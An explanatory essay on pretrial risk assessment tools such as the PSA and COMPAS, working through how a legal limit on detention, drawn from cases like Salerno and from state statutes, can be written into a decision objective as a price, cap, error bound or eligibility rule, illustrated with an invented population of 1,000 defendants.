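# Writing a legal limit on detention into a predictive objective: proxies, trade-offs and what formalisation leaves out

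## Risk prediction and the decision to detain before trial

Pretrial detention is the jailing of a person who has been charged with a crime but not yet convicted of it. Zeng (2026), in the federal Bureau of Justice Statistics report *Jail Inmates in 2024*, counted 450,700 unconvicted people in local jails in the United States at midyear 2024, or 68% of all inmates, though some were held for reasons other than a pending charge. Many courts now consult a risk assessment tool when they decide whom to hold. The tool is a statistical formula that estimates how likely an accused person is to miss court or be arrested again if released. By 2018, more than 60 jurisdictions, home to a quarter of the country's population, used one, according to *Making Sense of Pretrial Risk Assessments*, an article for defence lawyers in The Champion.

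A prediction of this kind does not determine how many people a court should jail, or on what grounds. The Supreme Court, in *United States v. Salerno* (1987), called detention before trial "the carefully limited exception". Anyone who wants a formula to recommend detention must therefore write that limit into the formula or impose it from outside.

### From arrest to trial

After an arrest, the police book the suspect and normally take her to jail. Her first chance of release comes at a hearing before a judge or magistrate, often called the first appearance. According to the legal treatise chapter *Pretrial Release and Pretrial Detention*, this hearing usually takes place within 24 hours of arrest, weekends aside. *Pretrial Services*, a public guide from Fulton County Superior Court in Georgia, gives 24 to 48 hours. Further hearings and a formal plea come before any trial, and procedures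 vary from place to place.

Federal law sets out the judge's choices most plainly. Under the United States Code's chapter *Release and Detention Pending Judicial Proceedings* (2024), the judge must make one of four orders:

- release on the person's own promise to return, or on a bond that requires no money up front;
- release on conditions, such as a curfew, regular reporting to an agency, or no contact with the alleged victim;
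- a hold of up to ten working days, so that another authority can revoke an earlier release or begin deportation;
- detention until trial, which requires a hearing and a finding that no set of conditions would be enough.

A judge has to decide whether to detain a defendant before trial without knowing what the defendant would do if released. The decision can have serious consequences for the defendant. The Champion points out that 48 hours in jail can be enough to lose a job, a home or custody of a child. People who entered local jails in the year to June 2024 stayed 31 days on average, according to Zeng, whose figures include both convicted and unconvicted people.

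### Two tools: the Public Safety Assessment and COMPAS

Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy, created the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in 2013. Its researchers started with 1.5 million cases from nearly 300 jurisdictions, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, an initiative that helps courts use the tool. They could analyse only about half of these cases, because in the rest the person had stayed in jail or the record was incomplete.

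The PSA requires no interview. Court staff enter nine facts: the person's age at arrest, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was already pending, any earlier misdemeanour, felony and violent convictions, any missed hearings in the past two years, any older ones, and any past sentence of incarceration. The tool then produces a separate score for each of three events, which Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* defines. A "failure to appear" is a missed hearing to which the court responds with a warrant or something similar. A "new criminal arrest" is any arrest during release, including one by citation or summons. A "new violent criminal arrest" is an arrest during release for a violent offence. The tool reports the first two on scales from 1 to 6 and the third as a "violence flag", present or absent. Under the same body's *PSA Requirements* (2022),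 users may not combine the three into one number.

The arithmetic is easy to follow, although those rules forbid staff to do it by hand. Suppose a man of 21 is arrested for theft while another charge is pending. He has one misdemeanour conviction, one hearing missed last year and nothing else on his record. The points tables in *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) give him 4 points for failure to appear (1 for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 2 for the missed hearing), which convert to a score of 4. For a new arrest he gets 7 points (3 for the pending charge, 2 for being under 23, and 1 each for the conviction and the missed hearing), which convert to a score of 5. For a new violent arrest he gets 2 points, and the flag appears at 4. If the charge were a violent assault instead of theft, he would get 2 more points, which would trigger the flag, but his other two scores would not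 change.

Before a jurisdiction adopts the PSA, it must draw up a Release Conditions Matrix, a local table that matches scores to conditions of release. The scores alone are not recommendations. The jurisdiction decides how cautious to be when it draws up the table, and that is a policy choice that the statistics do not determine.

COMPAS, a commercial product of Northpointe (now Equivant), is a family of scales for use at any stage from jail booking to parole. Three of the scales predict misconduct. Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) describes a general recidivism scale, built to predict any new misdemeanour or felony within two years; a violent recidivism scale, built to predict new offences against persons; and a pretrial release scale. The pretrial scale predicts a combined event, either a failure to appear *or* a new felony arrest, so a judge cannot tell from a high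 score whether a person may forget a court date or may commit a robbery.

The second version of the pretrial scale uses eight inputs, listed in Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019). Five concern the person's record and current case: pending charges, the type of the most serious current charge, past jail terms of more than 30 days, missed hearings, and arrests while on an earlier release. The other three are drug history, time in the community, and employment or schooling. Northpointe fitted the scale to data on 2,831 felony defendants in one Michigan county, all of whom had been released. It publishes the inputs but discloses the weights only to licensed users and stakeholders.

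COMPAS ranks a person's risk from 1 to 10 relative to a comparison group, though readers can easily mistake the score for a probability. In an example from the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS*, a person who scores 4 appears less risky than 60% of the group and riskier than 30% of it. If the group consists of very violent people, someone with a low rank can still pose a considerable risk. The guide adds that the scales identify "groups of high-risk offenders - not a particular high-risk individual", and the same is true of the PSA and any other tool of this type.

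Much of the published research on COMPAS draws on recidivism scores from Broward County, Florida, rather than on the tool's pretrial scale. Most defendants there answer a COMPAS questionnaire when they are booked into jail. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the journalists Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) compared the recidivism scores with people's records over the following two years. The Broward figures therefore describe two years of conduct, longer than most people wait for a trial.

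### From a score to a decision

The decision-maker wants to predict the *target outcome*, such as whether this person would commit a violent offence if released. Databases record arrests rather than this outcome, so developers use a *proxy label*, a recorded event that takes the place of the target outcome. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) are open about this substitution in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, which treats detention as an optimisation problem. They define the outcome mathematically as whether a defendant would have committed a violent crime, but in their Broward County data they use whether police arrested the defendant for one within two years. Arrests depend on policing as well as on conduct, so the proxy label can differ from the target outcome.

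An *objective function* is the quantity that a system is built to maximise or minimise. Pretrial risk assessment involves two, which discussions often confuse. A developer fits a tool by choosing the weights that bring its predictions closest to the recorded outcomes, and this objective takes no account of detention. A *decision rule*, which turns each prediction into "detain" or "release", needs its own objective, stated in offences, people held, or some combination. The simplest decision rule sets a *detention threshold*, a predicted probability above which it recommends detention.

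A *constraint* is a condition that every acceptable solution must meet, however much breaking it would improve the objective. *A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool* (Faddoul, Ruhrmann and Lee, 2020) describes a court system whose goal is to secure the defendant's appearance and the community's safety, subject to "the constraint of limiting unnecessary incarceration". The phrase is clear to a reader, but an optimiser could not apply it without a definition of unnecessary detention and a limit on the number of such detentions.

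### A thousand defendants

An invented population makes the choices easier to see. Suppose 1,000 people come before a court, and suppose that their true risks of committing a violent offence if released are known:

| Group | People | Risk of a violent offence if released | Expected offences |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 2% | 10 |
| B | 300 | 5% | 15 |
| C | 150 | 16% | 24 |
| D | 50 | 40% | 20 |

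If the court releases everyone, it should expect 69 offences, counting at most one per person. The *base rate*, the share of a population in which the outcome occurs, is 6.9%. The example assumes better conditions than a real court faces. It counts offences rather than arrests, treats the risks as exact, and assumes that jail prevents every offence the person would have committed outside.

If the court detains everyone above a threshold of 10%, it holds groups C and D, 200 people in all. Of these, 44 would have offended if released. They are true positives, and detention has prevented their offences. The other 156 would not have offended. They are false positives, and each is a *needless detention*. Among the 800 people released, 25 go on to offend (false negatives, or *missed offences*) and 775 do not (true negatives). All of these are expected numbers. Nobody can identify the 156, because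 the court cannot observe what a detained person would have done if released.

Two ratios summarise the false positives. The *false positive rate* is the share of people who would not offend whom the rule detains (156 out of 931, or about 17%). *Precision* is the share of people detained who would have offended (44 out of 200, or 22%). Published work does not always distinguish the two. Faddoul and colleagues report that, in data from Kentucky, about 3% of released people with a score of 5 on the PSA's violence scale had a new violent incident on record, and they call the remaining 97% a false positive rate. But that is a share of the people flagged, so it is one minus precision, and the false positive rate could be far lower.

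Precision in practice can fall well below the example's 22%. The Champion reports that only 8.6% to 11% of the people given the PSA's violence flag were rearrested on a violent charge within six months, and the Kentucky data suggest an even lower figure.

Detention is *unwarranted* when the law does not permit it on the grounds, evidence and procedure available when the judge orders it. This is different from needless detention, because a judge may lawfully hold a person who would not have offended, or may have no lawful basis for holding someone who would have.

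### What happens without a limit

Suppose a system is instructed only to minimise violent offences by released people. Releasing a person with risk *p* adds *p* to the expected number of offences, while detaining them adds nothing. Detention therefore improves the objective whenever *p* is above zero, and the best solution is to detain all 1,000 people. The 500 people in group A would be detained to prevent 10 offences, and would still be detained if that prevented only one. A more accurate model might move people between groups, but the best solution would still be to detain everyone as long as nobody's risk is exactly zero.

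Conversely, a system designed only to minimise the number of people detained releases everyone, including the 50 people in group D, and prevents none of the 69 offences.

Asking for the most accurate decisions does not help either, although it sounds like a neutral compromise. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the rule detains a person who would have offended or releases one who would not. Releasing everyone is right 931 times in 1,000, while detaining groups C and D is right only 819 times. Since nobody in the example is more likely than not to offend, every detention lowers expected accuracy, and the most accurate rule is to release everyone. Faddoul and colleagues make the same observation about missed hearings in Kentucky, where 14.8% of released defendants failed to appear, so always releasing would be right about 85% of the time. They add that this rule would vastly outperform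 the PSA, with its "predictive utility" of 64%. That does not follow, because the 64% is the chance that the tool gives a higher score to a random defendant who missed court than to a random one who appeared. It measures ranking and cannot be compared with a percentage of correct decisions. Their example does show that accuracy is a poor objective when the outcome is uncommon.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues put both extremes into a single formula. Their objective counts the violent crimes that detention prevents and subtracts a charge for each person detained, measured in crimes prevented. If the charge is zero, the best rule detains everyone; if it is one whole crime per detention, the best rule detains no one. Between the two lies every policy that a court might seriously consider. For the invented population, the thresholds that make a difference are these:

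| Rule | People held | Offences prevented | Needless detentions | Missed offences | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 69 | 0% | – |
| Detain above 30% | 50 | 20 | 30 | 49 | 3% | 40% |
| Detain above 10% | 200 | 44 | 156 | 25 | 17% | 22% |
| Detain above 3% | 500 | 59 | 441 | 10 | 47% | 12% |
| Detain everyone | 1,000 | 69 | 931 | 0 | 100% | 7% |

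Each step down the table prevents fewer offences per detention. Detaining group D requires 2.5 detentions for every offence prevented. Adding group C takes a little over 6 for each further offence prevented, adding group B takes 20, and adding group A takes 50. At some point in that series, detention presumably stops being a carefully limited exception, but the figures don't show where.

One of the rules in the table might express the law's limit on detaining these thousand people, or possibly none does. A rule could be chosen by setting a penalty for each detention, capping the number of people held or limiting one of the error rates. But every rule in the table treats the 150 people in group C alike, because it uses only their estimated risk of 16%, while a judge may have heard that one of them would be no danger to anybody under a curfew and that the evidence against another is thin.

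## When detention is unwarranted in law

Under the Bail Reform Act of 1984, a federal judge could not decide whether to detain the 150 people in group C based only on their shared risk of 16%. She would have to consider each person's charge, the strength of the evidence, and whether a curfew or some other condition would do instead of jail, and she would have to give each person a hearing. The Supreme Court upheld the Act in 1987, and its reasons show what American judges mean when they call pretrial detention a limited exception.

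### From *Stack* to *Salerno*

The Court's leading early case concerned the amount of bail. In 1951, twelve people in California faced charges of conspiring to violate the Smith Act, a law against advocating the violent overthrow of the government. The trial court set bail at $50,000 for each. The defendants gave evidence about their finances, families, health and past records. The government's only evidence was a record showing that four other people, convicted under the same Act in New York, had forfeited their bail, and the government offered nothing to connect those four with the twelve.

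In *Stack v. Boyle* (1951), the Supreme Court held that bail is "excessive" under the Eighth Amendment when it is higher than an amount reasonably calculated to bring the defendant to trial. A court must base that amount on evidence about each defendant. The justices wrote that inferring a need for unusually high bail from an indictment alone is "an arbitrary act".

*Stack* does not rule out risk scores, even though they also rest on what other people did. The government had pointed to four people without arguing that the twelve resembled them in anything but the charge, whereas a tool like the PSA at least uses the defendant's own record to connect her to earlier defendants. A score still omits whatever distinguishes her from other people with the same record. Justice Jackson, in a separate opinion, objected to the uniform bail for a similar reason: "Each defendant stands before the bar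 of justice as an individual." He also accepted that some people on bail will flee, and called this "a calculated risk which the law takes". On that view, a rule that tolerated no missed court dates would be stricter than the law.

*Stack* concerned the risk of flight. The Bail Reform Act of 1984 also allowed judges to detain people for being dangerous. Two years later, prosecutors used the Act against Anthony Salerno and Vincent Cafaro, whom they described as the boss and a captain of the Genovese crime family. The charges included conspiracy to murder. Prosecutors relied largely on wiretapped conversations and offered two witnesses who would link Salerno to murder plots. The trial judge ordered both men held, but an appeals court reversed the order because, in its view, the Constitution forbids jailing people simply to prevent future crimes.

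The Supreme Court disagreed, by six votes to three, in *United States v. Salerno* (1987). Chief Justice Rehnquist, writing for the Court, first classed this kind of detention as regulation, not punishment, because Congress meant to prevent crime and the detention was not excessive for that purpose. He then argued that public safety can sometimes outweigh a person's liberty, as when the government detains enemy aliens in wartime or people whose mental illness makes them dangerous. Finally, he found the Act narrow enough to qualify. It covers only serious charges, the government must prove its case at a prompt hearing, and another statute limits how long a person can wait for trial.

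The phrase "carefully limited exception" comes at the end of the opinion and describes a statute with these features. Rehnquist attaches no number to it, and his argument doesn't depend on how many people courts detain. A court that respects every one of the limits could still detain a large share of its defendants, and a low detention rate doesn't show that a court has respected any of them.

The decision is also narrow. Salerno and Cafaro challenged the Act as a whole, so they had to show that it could not be valid in any circumstances. The Court held only that the Act can lawfully authorise detaining some people. It did not decide whether a statute lacking one of these safeguards would be unconstitutional, and it expressly left open how long a person can be held before detention becomes punitive rather than regulatory.

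Justice Marshall, dissenting, thought that the majority's distinction between regulation and punishment could justify almost anything. He imagined Congress finding that unemployed people commit a large share of violent crime and that much of it happens at night. By the majority's reasoning, Congress could then put unemployed people under a dusk-to-dawn curfew and call it regulation. The majority could reply that the Act applies only to people whom there is good reason to suspect of a serious crime, and that the government must then prove something about the particular person. But if the judge at the hearing adopts only the average risk of a statistical group, detention differs much less from Marshall's curfew.

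Marshall also revealed that prosecutors had agreed to release Cafaro on a $1 million bond after he became an informant. They had earlier persuaded the trial judge that no condition would make his release safe.

### What a federal judge must find

Under the Act, the judge considers her options in order, starting with the mildest. She may add conditions such as a curfew only if simple release would not reasonably assure the defendant's appearance or would endanger someone, and she must then choose the least restrictive condition, or combination of conditions, that would be enough. The statute lists fourteen kinds of condition, including keeping a job, giving up firearms, undergoing treatment for addiction, and returning to custody after work. The fourteenth covers any other condition that is reasonably necessary.

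Detention until trial is the last resort, and only some cases qualify for the hearing it requires. A prosecutor can ask for a hearing if the defendant is accused of:

- a crime of violence;
- an offence that carries life imprisonment or death;
- a drug offence with a maximum sentence of ten years or more;
- any felony, if he has two or more earlier convictions for offences of these kinds;
- certain other felonies, such as those involving a firearm or a child victim.

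For any other charge, the prosecutor or the judge can call for a hearing only if there is a serious risk that the defendant will flee, obstruct justice, or threaten a witness or juror. A general risk of violence is not enough. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance of a violent offence for a man accused of petty theft on federal land, and nothing suggests that he would flee or threaten a witness. Even if the model is perfectly calibrated, the prosecutor has no grounds to request a hearing. The judge can impose conditions on the man's release but cannot detain him until trial.

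At the hearing, the judge must ask whether any conditions of release will reasonably assure both the defendant's appearance and other people's safety. Since the conditions must achieve both, either flight risk or danger alone can justify detention.

The standard of proof depends on the ground for detention. The Act requires "clear and convincing evidence" for facts that support a finding of danger. It sets no standard for flight risk, and federal appeals courts have generally required only a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the claim is more likely true than not. The Ninth Circuit took this view in *United States v. Motamedi* (1985).

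As the statute is worded, the clear and convincing evidence standard applies to the facts behind the judge's finding that no conditions will reasonably assure safety. She does not have to find clear and convincing evidence that the defendant *will offend*. Rehnquist described the rule slightly differently, saying that the government must prove by clear and convincing evidence that no conditions can reasonably assure safety. On either reading, whatever number one assigns to "clear and convincing", a predicted probability of violence does not settle whether the government has met the standard, because a 40% risk might fall to 5% under a curfew or might not fall at all.

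The hearing lets the defendant challenge the government's case. He has a right to a lawyer, whom the court must appoint if he cannot afford one, and he may testify, call witnesses and cross-examine the government's witnesses. The ordinary rules of evidence do not apply, so either side can summarise what its evidence would show instead of presenting it, as prosecutors did in Salerno's case. The hearing should take place at the first appearance, but the defence can ordinarily delay it by up to five days and the prosecution by up to three, not counting weekends and holidays, and the defendant stays in jail in the meantime. A judge who orders detention must give written findings and reasons, and the defendant can appeal at once.

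The judge must consider four kinds of information: the nature of the charge, the weight of the evidence, the defendant's history and characteristics, and how serious a danger his release would pose. The PSA's nine facts cover some of this, mainly his criminal record, missed hearings, and whether the charge is violent. They do not include the weight of the evidence, or the family ties, employment and health that the Act lists under history and characteristics. Two defendants with the same scores could therefore have quite different hearings.

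For certain charges, the Act starts from the opposite presumption. For example, if there is probable cause to believe that a person committed a drug offence with a maximum sentence of ten years or more, the judge must presume that no conditions will be enough. The defendant can rebut this presumption. Similar presumptions apply to some firearms, terrorism and child-victim offences, and to some people with a recent conviction for a serious crime committed while on release. For a drug defendant, the presumption works rather like a prediction rule whose only input is the charge, though Congress chose the rule without fitting it to each person's chance of fleeing or offending.

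### How the limit varies from place to place

A court can also detain someone without making any of these findings, by setting bail he cannot pay. The federal Act forbids financial conditions that result in detention, but many state courts still rely on money bail. In Harris County, Texas, a federal court found that cash bail for misdemeanours worsened poverty without meaningfully promoting public safety or attendance at court. Under a 2019 settlement, the ODonnell consent decree, most people charged with misdemeanours there can now leave jail without paying.

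On 5 October 2026, a federal judge, Lee Rosenthal, refused requests from Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, and four county judges to cancel the decree (Nguyen, 2026, *Harris County's cashless bail policy for misdemeanors upheld*). They relied on a 2023 appeals court decision that federal courts should largely stay out of pending state prosecutions. Paxton also argued that the decree conflicted with state laws of 2021 and 2025 that restrict release without cash. Rosenthal refused because the requests came years after the appeals court's decision. The next day, a statement by the Harris County Public Defender's Office (2026), *On the U.S. District Court Decision*, described the ruling as proof that a fairer and more effective system was already working. The office defends the people who benefit from the decree, and a ruling about late filing does not prove that the system works. The ruling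 keeps the policy in place without deciding how far the Constitution limits detention of people who cannot afford bail.

In New York, the main dispute is over the grounds for detention. Under the bail statute published by the New York State Senate, a judge must decide whether the defendant "poses a risk of flight to avoid prosecution" and how much control is needed to bring him back to court. Danger to the public is not part of this general test. Fanelli (2026), in *Blakeman touts 'dangerousness standard' in setting bail, claiming crime is up*, reported that Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor, campaigned for a "dangerousness standard" in August 2026. Fanelli added that the crime figures were more complicated than Blakeman's account of a statewide crime wave.

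New York judges must also explain their choice on the record or in writing (Public.Law, *N.Y. Criminal Procedure Law Section 510.30*). The New York State Unified Court System's *Reasons for a Securing Order* reports that in *People ex rel. Kon v. Maginley-Liddie* (2025), the state's highest court held that a trial court had been wrong to jail a defendant without making the individual determination that the statute requires.

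New Jersey and Illinois allow detention for danger as well as flight. New Jersey's Criminal Justice Reform Act, in force since 2017, and Illinois's Pretrial Fairness Act, in force since September 2023, both require clear and convincing evidence for either ground. New Jersey also allows detention on the ground of obstruction of justice, and it presumes release for everyone except people charged with murder or a crime that carries a life sentence.

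Illinois abolished money bail. To detain a defendant, prosecutors must show strong proof that the defendant committed an offence on a statutory list, a real threat to safety or a likelihood of "willful flight", and that no conditions of release would be enough. Isolated missed hearings do not by themselves count as evidence of wilful flight. The statute also bars judges from denying release on the basis of a risk assessment tool alone.

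The European Court of Human Rights applies a looser test, with no fixed standard of proof comparable to "clear and convincing evidence". Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows detention on reasonable suspicion of an offence in order to bring a person before a court, and it entitles that person to trial within a reasonable time or release pending trial. In *Buzadji v. Moldova* (2016), the Court held that even when a judge first orders detention, soon after arrest, the judge must give "relevant and sufficient" reasons in addition to suspicion, such as a danger that the person will abscond, interfere with witnesses or offend again. In suitable cases the Court also accepts the prevention of public disorder as a reason, but no pretrial risk tool predicts public disorder.

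These differences would change who could be detained in the invented population. Detaining everyone above a 30% threshold means holding the 50 people in group D, who have a 40% risk of violence. If they pose no risk of flight, a judge applying New York's general test would have no reason to hold any of them. In Illinois, a judge could hold those whose charges are on the list, if prosecutors proved the rest of their case. A designer therefore has to choose a jurisdiction before writing its legal limit into an objective.

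### Three meanings of "unwarranted"

People mean different things when they call a detention "unwarranted". They may mean that it was needless because the detainee would not have offended if released, that the evidence did not meet the legal standard, or that the judge did not follow the required procedure, for example by refusing to hear the defendant's witnesses.

A detention is unwarranted in law if the evidence for it was inadequate or the procedure was faulty. An appeals court can check for both by reading the record of the hearing. The legality of the order does not depend on whether the person would have offended if released, which the court cannot check.

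Suppose a woman belongs to group B, where 15 out of 300 people would commit a violent offence if released, and she is one of the 15. At her hearing, nothing distinguishes her from the other 299, so her estimated risk is 5%. Detaining her would prevent a real offence and so would not be needless, but it would be unwarranted, because a 5% risk alone is not clear and convincing evidence that only jail will keep people safe. Releasing her would be correct in law, even though it would result in a missed offence. An objective that counts only prevented offences would rank detaining her above releasing her.

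Suppose a man has a 60% risk of offending but would not have offended if released. He faces a federal charge of armed robbery, and two witnesses testify that he sent people to threaten the victim while he was under supervision in an earlier case. The judge holds a full hearing, considers a curfew and a ban on contact, and explains in writing why neither would work. His detention is needless but lawful. It would have been unlawful, even if he had been certain to offend, if the judge had refused him a lawyer or if the evidence had shown that a curfew would be enough.

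The last case is a man who is likely to miss court because he loses track of dates. Say his chance of missing a hearing is 50% if nobody contacts him and 10% if the court sends him a text message. The reminder is a less restrictive alternative, so if it reasonably assures his appearance, detention is unwarranted, even though a tool that reports 50% may be accurate about what happens when nobody contacts him. Whether detention is also needless depends on whether release includes the reminder, because he would probably attend with it but has only an even chance of attending without it.

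New York courts cannot choose between these two versions of release. *N.Y. Criminal Procedure Law Section 510.43* (Public.Law) requires courts, or an agency acting for them, to notify people released on their own recognisance or under non-monetary conditions of every court date in advance, by text message, telephone, email or post. The relevant risk there is therefore the 10%. A tool fitted to data from before such a rule could overstate the chance that people will miss court.

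### Why flight and danger need separate findings

A man who loses track of dates may pose no risk of flight. New York's test concerns flight "to avoid prosecution", and forgetting a hearing is not an attempt to do that. Under the federal Act, the judge ultimately considers "appearance", which is broader than flight. But when the charge itself does not qualify the case for a detention hearing, the prosecutor must show a serious risk that the defendant will *flee*. The PSA's "failure to appear" score does not separate flight from other missed appearances. If a court issues a warrant in both cases, the tool counts a woman who oversleeps and comes in the next morning the same as a man who leaves the country.

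Dangerous conduct is different from both flight and missed court dates, and the law treats it differently. In federal court, detaining someone as dangerous usually requires stronger proof than detaining them as a flight risk, and in New York danger is not a general ground for detention. Courts can use text messages to remind defendants of court dates and stay-away orders to protect victims, but neither remedy can replace the other.

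A tool that merges flight and danger, as the COMPAS pretrial scale does, discards the information a judge needs in order to apply these rules. Suppose a tool of this kind reports an exact probability, and that for each of three defendants the two events are independent:

| Defendant | Chance of missing court | Chance of a new felony arrest | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 28% | 3% | 30% |
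| Ben | 4% | 27% | 30% |
| Carl | 17% | 16% | 30% |

The combined chance is one minus the chance that neither event happens. For Ana, that is 1 − (0.72 × 0.97), or about 30%. All three receive the same score. Ana may need only a reminder. Ben's risk is mostly of a new arrest, so a New York judge who detained him because of the combined score would be holding him largely on a ground that the general test does not include. Carl's detention is perhaps the hardest to justify, because neither of his risks stands out. He would exceed a 25% threshold on the combined score even if the evidence of flight and the evidence of danger each fell short of its own standard.

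Separate scores, like those the PSA reports, avoid this problem unless someone later adds them together. A designer could do so in the decision rule by detaining everyone whose weighted total for flight and danger is high enough. The judge would then need to look at the separate scores to see whether either ground could support detention by itself.

Even with separate scores, a prediction covers only part of what a federal judge has to decide. The table below sorts the elements of that decision into probabilities, causal claims about what a measure would change (such as whether a curfew would prevent an assault), and procedures.

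| Legal element | What the judge must establish in federal court | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible case | The charge is on the statutory list, or there is a serious risk of flight, obstruction or threats to witnesses or jurors | Procedure; the second route also requires a probability |
| Suspicion of the charged crime | There is probable cause to believe that the person committed it | Probability, about the past |
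| Flight | The person may not appear for court | Probability |
| Danger | The person may harm someone, and how seriously | Probability, together with a judgement of severity |
| No sufficient conditions | No available condition or combination would reasonably assure appearance and safety | Causal claim |
| Standard of proof | The evidence is clear and convincing for danger; courts generally require a preponderance for flight | Probability, in the sense of how sure the judge must be |
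| Adversarial hearing | The person had a lawyer and a chance to give evidence and question witnesses | Procedure |
| Reasons and review | The judge gave written findings, and the person can appeal | Procedure |

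## Ways to write a limit on detention into an objective

A risk score covers only part of what a federal judge must decide, but a formula that uses one can still cap the number of people recommended for detention or set a minimum risk for recommending it. There are at least six ways to write such a limit, and some of them lead to the same recommendations in one population but very different ones in another.

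### Charging a price for each detention

Corbett-Davies and colleagues begin with one benefit and one cost. Let *X* stand for everything the court knows about a defendant. Let *Y* equal 1 if she would commit a violent crime on release, and 0 if she would not. A decision rule *d* gives each defendant a probability of detention, *d*(*X*), from 0 (certain release) to 1 (certain detention). The *detention price*, *c*, is the cost of holding one person, measured in crimes prevented, and lies between 0 and 1. The objective is then

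u(d, c) = E[Y · d(X)] − c · E[d(X)]

where E means the average over all defendants. Multiplied by the number of defendants, the first term is the expected number of crimes that detention prevents, and the second is the expected number of people held, times the price.

Nobody knows *Y* at the time of the hearing. But among defendants who look the same to the court, the average of *Y* is simply their risk, *p*(*X*). Putting *p*(*X*) in place of *Y* and collecting terms gives

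u(d, c) = E[d(X) · (p(X) − c)]

Each defendant now contributes a separate term, so the best decision about one person doesn't depend on anyone else. Detaining a defendant raises the total if her risk is above *c*, because the bracket is then positive, and lowers it if her risk is below *c*. The best rule therefore detains exactly those people whose risk exceeds *c*, which makes *c* the detention threshold.

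In the invented population of 1,000, suppose the objective subtracts a penalty of 0.10 for each person detained. Detaining someone in group C, where the risk is 16%, then adds 0.06 to the objective, while detaining someone in group B, where the risk is 5%, subtracts 0.05. Detaining groups C and D prevents 44 offences and incurs a total penalty of 20, for a net gain of 24. The net gain is 15 if only group D is detained, and 9 if groups B, C and D are all detained.

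The derivation assumes that all violent crimes are equally harmful and that detention costs the same for everyone. Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that they could relax both assumptions without much effect on their formal results. Babii, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Binary Choice with Asymmetric Loss in a Data-Rich Environment*, work with a more general version, in which the decision-maker assigns a loss to each of the four possible results: true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. The losses may vary with the person's characteristics. The best threshold for that person is

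(net loss from a false positive) ÷ (net loss from a false positive + net loss from a false negative)

where a net loss is how much worse the mistake is than the correct decision would have been. With a price of *c*, needlessly detaining someone is worse than releasing her by *c*. Missing an offence is worse than preventing it by 1 − *c*, because the court suffers one crime but saves the cost of a detention. The fraction is then *c* ÷ (*c* + 1 − *c*), which is just *c*.

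In the general version, the objective's penalty for detention can vary between defendants, so using the same penalty for everyone is a choice. A court could set it at 0.10 for most defendants and 0.20 for a woman who is the only carer of a small child, which would make her threshold 20%. The right size of each penalty depends on how bad a needless detention is compared with a missed offence, which the derivation does not settle.

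### Fixing the number instead of the price

Legislators may find it easier to choose how many people to detain than to set a penalty for each detention. Suppose the court must hold exactly 200 of the 1,000 people and wants to prevent as many offences as possible. If it held someone from group B and released someone from group C, swapping them would prevent 0.11 more expected offences. It can keep making such swaps until everyone in jail is at least as risky as everyone released. So the best rule is again a threshold, and in this population it selects the same people as a penalty of 0.10 per detention.

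Proposition 3.3 of Corbett-Davies and colleagues shows that this connection holds generally. For every penalty per detention, there is exactly one detention rate at which the best rule under that penalty also prevents the most crime of any rule with that rate. The higher the penalty, the lower the rate.

In the proof, a court detains people in order of risk, starting with the riskiest. The benefit of each further detention falls with the person's risk, while its downside stays at *c*. The net benefit is therefore greatest when the last person detained has a risk of exactly *c*.

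In optimisation theory, a price that does the work of a limit is a *Lagrange multiplier*. Write *B* for the offences prevented, *N* for the number of people held and *K* for the most the court may hold. To maximise *B* while keeping *N* within *K*, one can instead maximise

B − λ(N − K)

where the multiplier λ is a charge for each person over the limit. Since λ*K* is the same whomever the court holds, this amounts to maximising *B* − λ*N*, which is the earlier objective with λ as the price. If λ is too low, the solution holds more than *K* people, and if it is too high, the solution holds fewer. At the right value it holds *K*. That value also measures how many more offences the court could prevent if it had room for one more person.

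A legislature that fixes a detention rate has therefore also set a trade-off between detention and the harm it prevents, even if nobody has calculated it. Corbett-Davies and colleagues fixed a rate of 30% when they used the Broward County data to estimate how much constraints on racial disparity would reduce public safety. They chose 30% because COMPAS had scored that share of defendants at 5 or above. That was reasonable for comparing rules, but it was not based on a judgement about how many people a court may lawfully detain.

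The proposition assumes that risk varies smoothly, with no large group of people at exactly the same level. The invented population has only four risk levels, so the match is looser, and any penalty per detention from 5% to just under 16% leads to the same 200 detentions. Under a limit of 150, the court would detain all 50 people in group D and 100 of the 150 in group C, chosen at random because the formula cannot distinguish between them. Real tools also produce ties, because the PSA's scales have only six values and COMPAS's have ten. Corbett-Davies and colleagues broke ties randomly, which is harmless in an analysis, but a judge who has to give written reasons for a detention could hardly cite a random draw.

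### Six forms of limit

Besides a price and a limit on numbers, a designer could restrict the errors a rule makes, or restrict which people it may select. The six forms are these:

- a *price*, which the objective charges for each person held;
- a *cap*, the largest number or share of defendants the court may hold;
- a *bound on the false positive rate*, which sets the highest rate allowed;
- a *bound on precision*, which sets the lowest precision allowed;
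- an *individual minimum*, which forbids detaining anybody whose own risk is below a set level;
- an *eligibility rule*, which removes some people from consideration whatever their risk, for example because of the charge.

The table applies each way of writing the limit to the invented population. In every row, the system prevents as many expected offences as the limit allows. The eligibility rule is a list of charges that happens to cover 40% of each group.

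| Limit | People held | Offences prevented | Lowest risk of anyone held | People held if every risk halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of 0.10 | 200 | 44 | 16% | 50 |
| Cap of 20% | 200 | 44 | 16% | 200 |
| False positive rate of at most 10% | 125 | 32 | 16% | 111 |
| Precision of at least 30% | 85 | 26 | 16% | 0 |
| Individual minimum of 30% | 50 | 20 | 40% | 0 |
| Eligibility rule alone | 400 | 28 | 2% | 400 |

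Of the 1,000 defendants, 931 would not offend, so a 10% bound on the false positive rate allows 93 needless detentions. Detaining group D accounts for 30 of them. Each person detained from group C adds 0.84 on average, so the system can detain 75 people from that group. It detains people from group C before group B because this prevents more offences for each needless detention.

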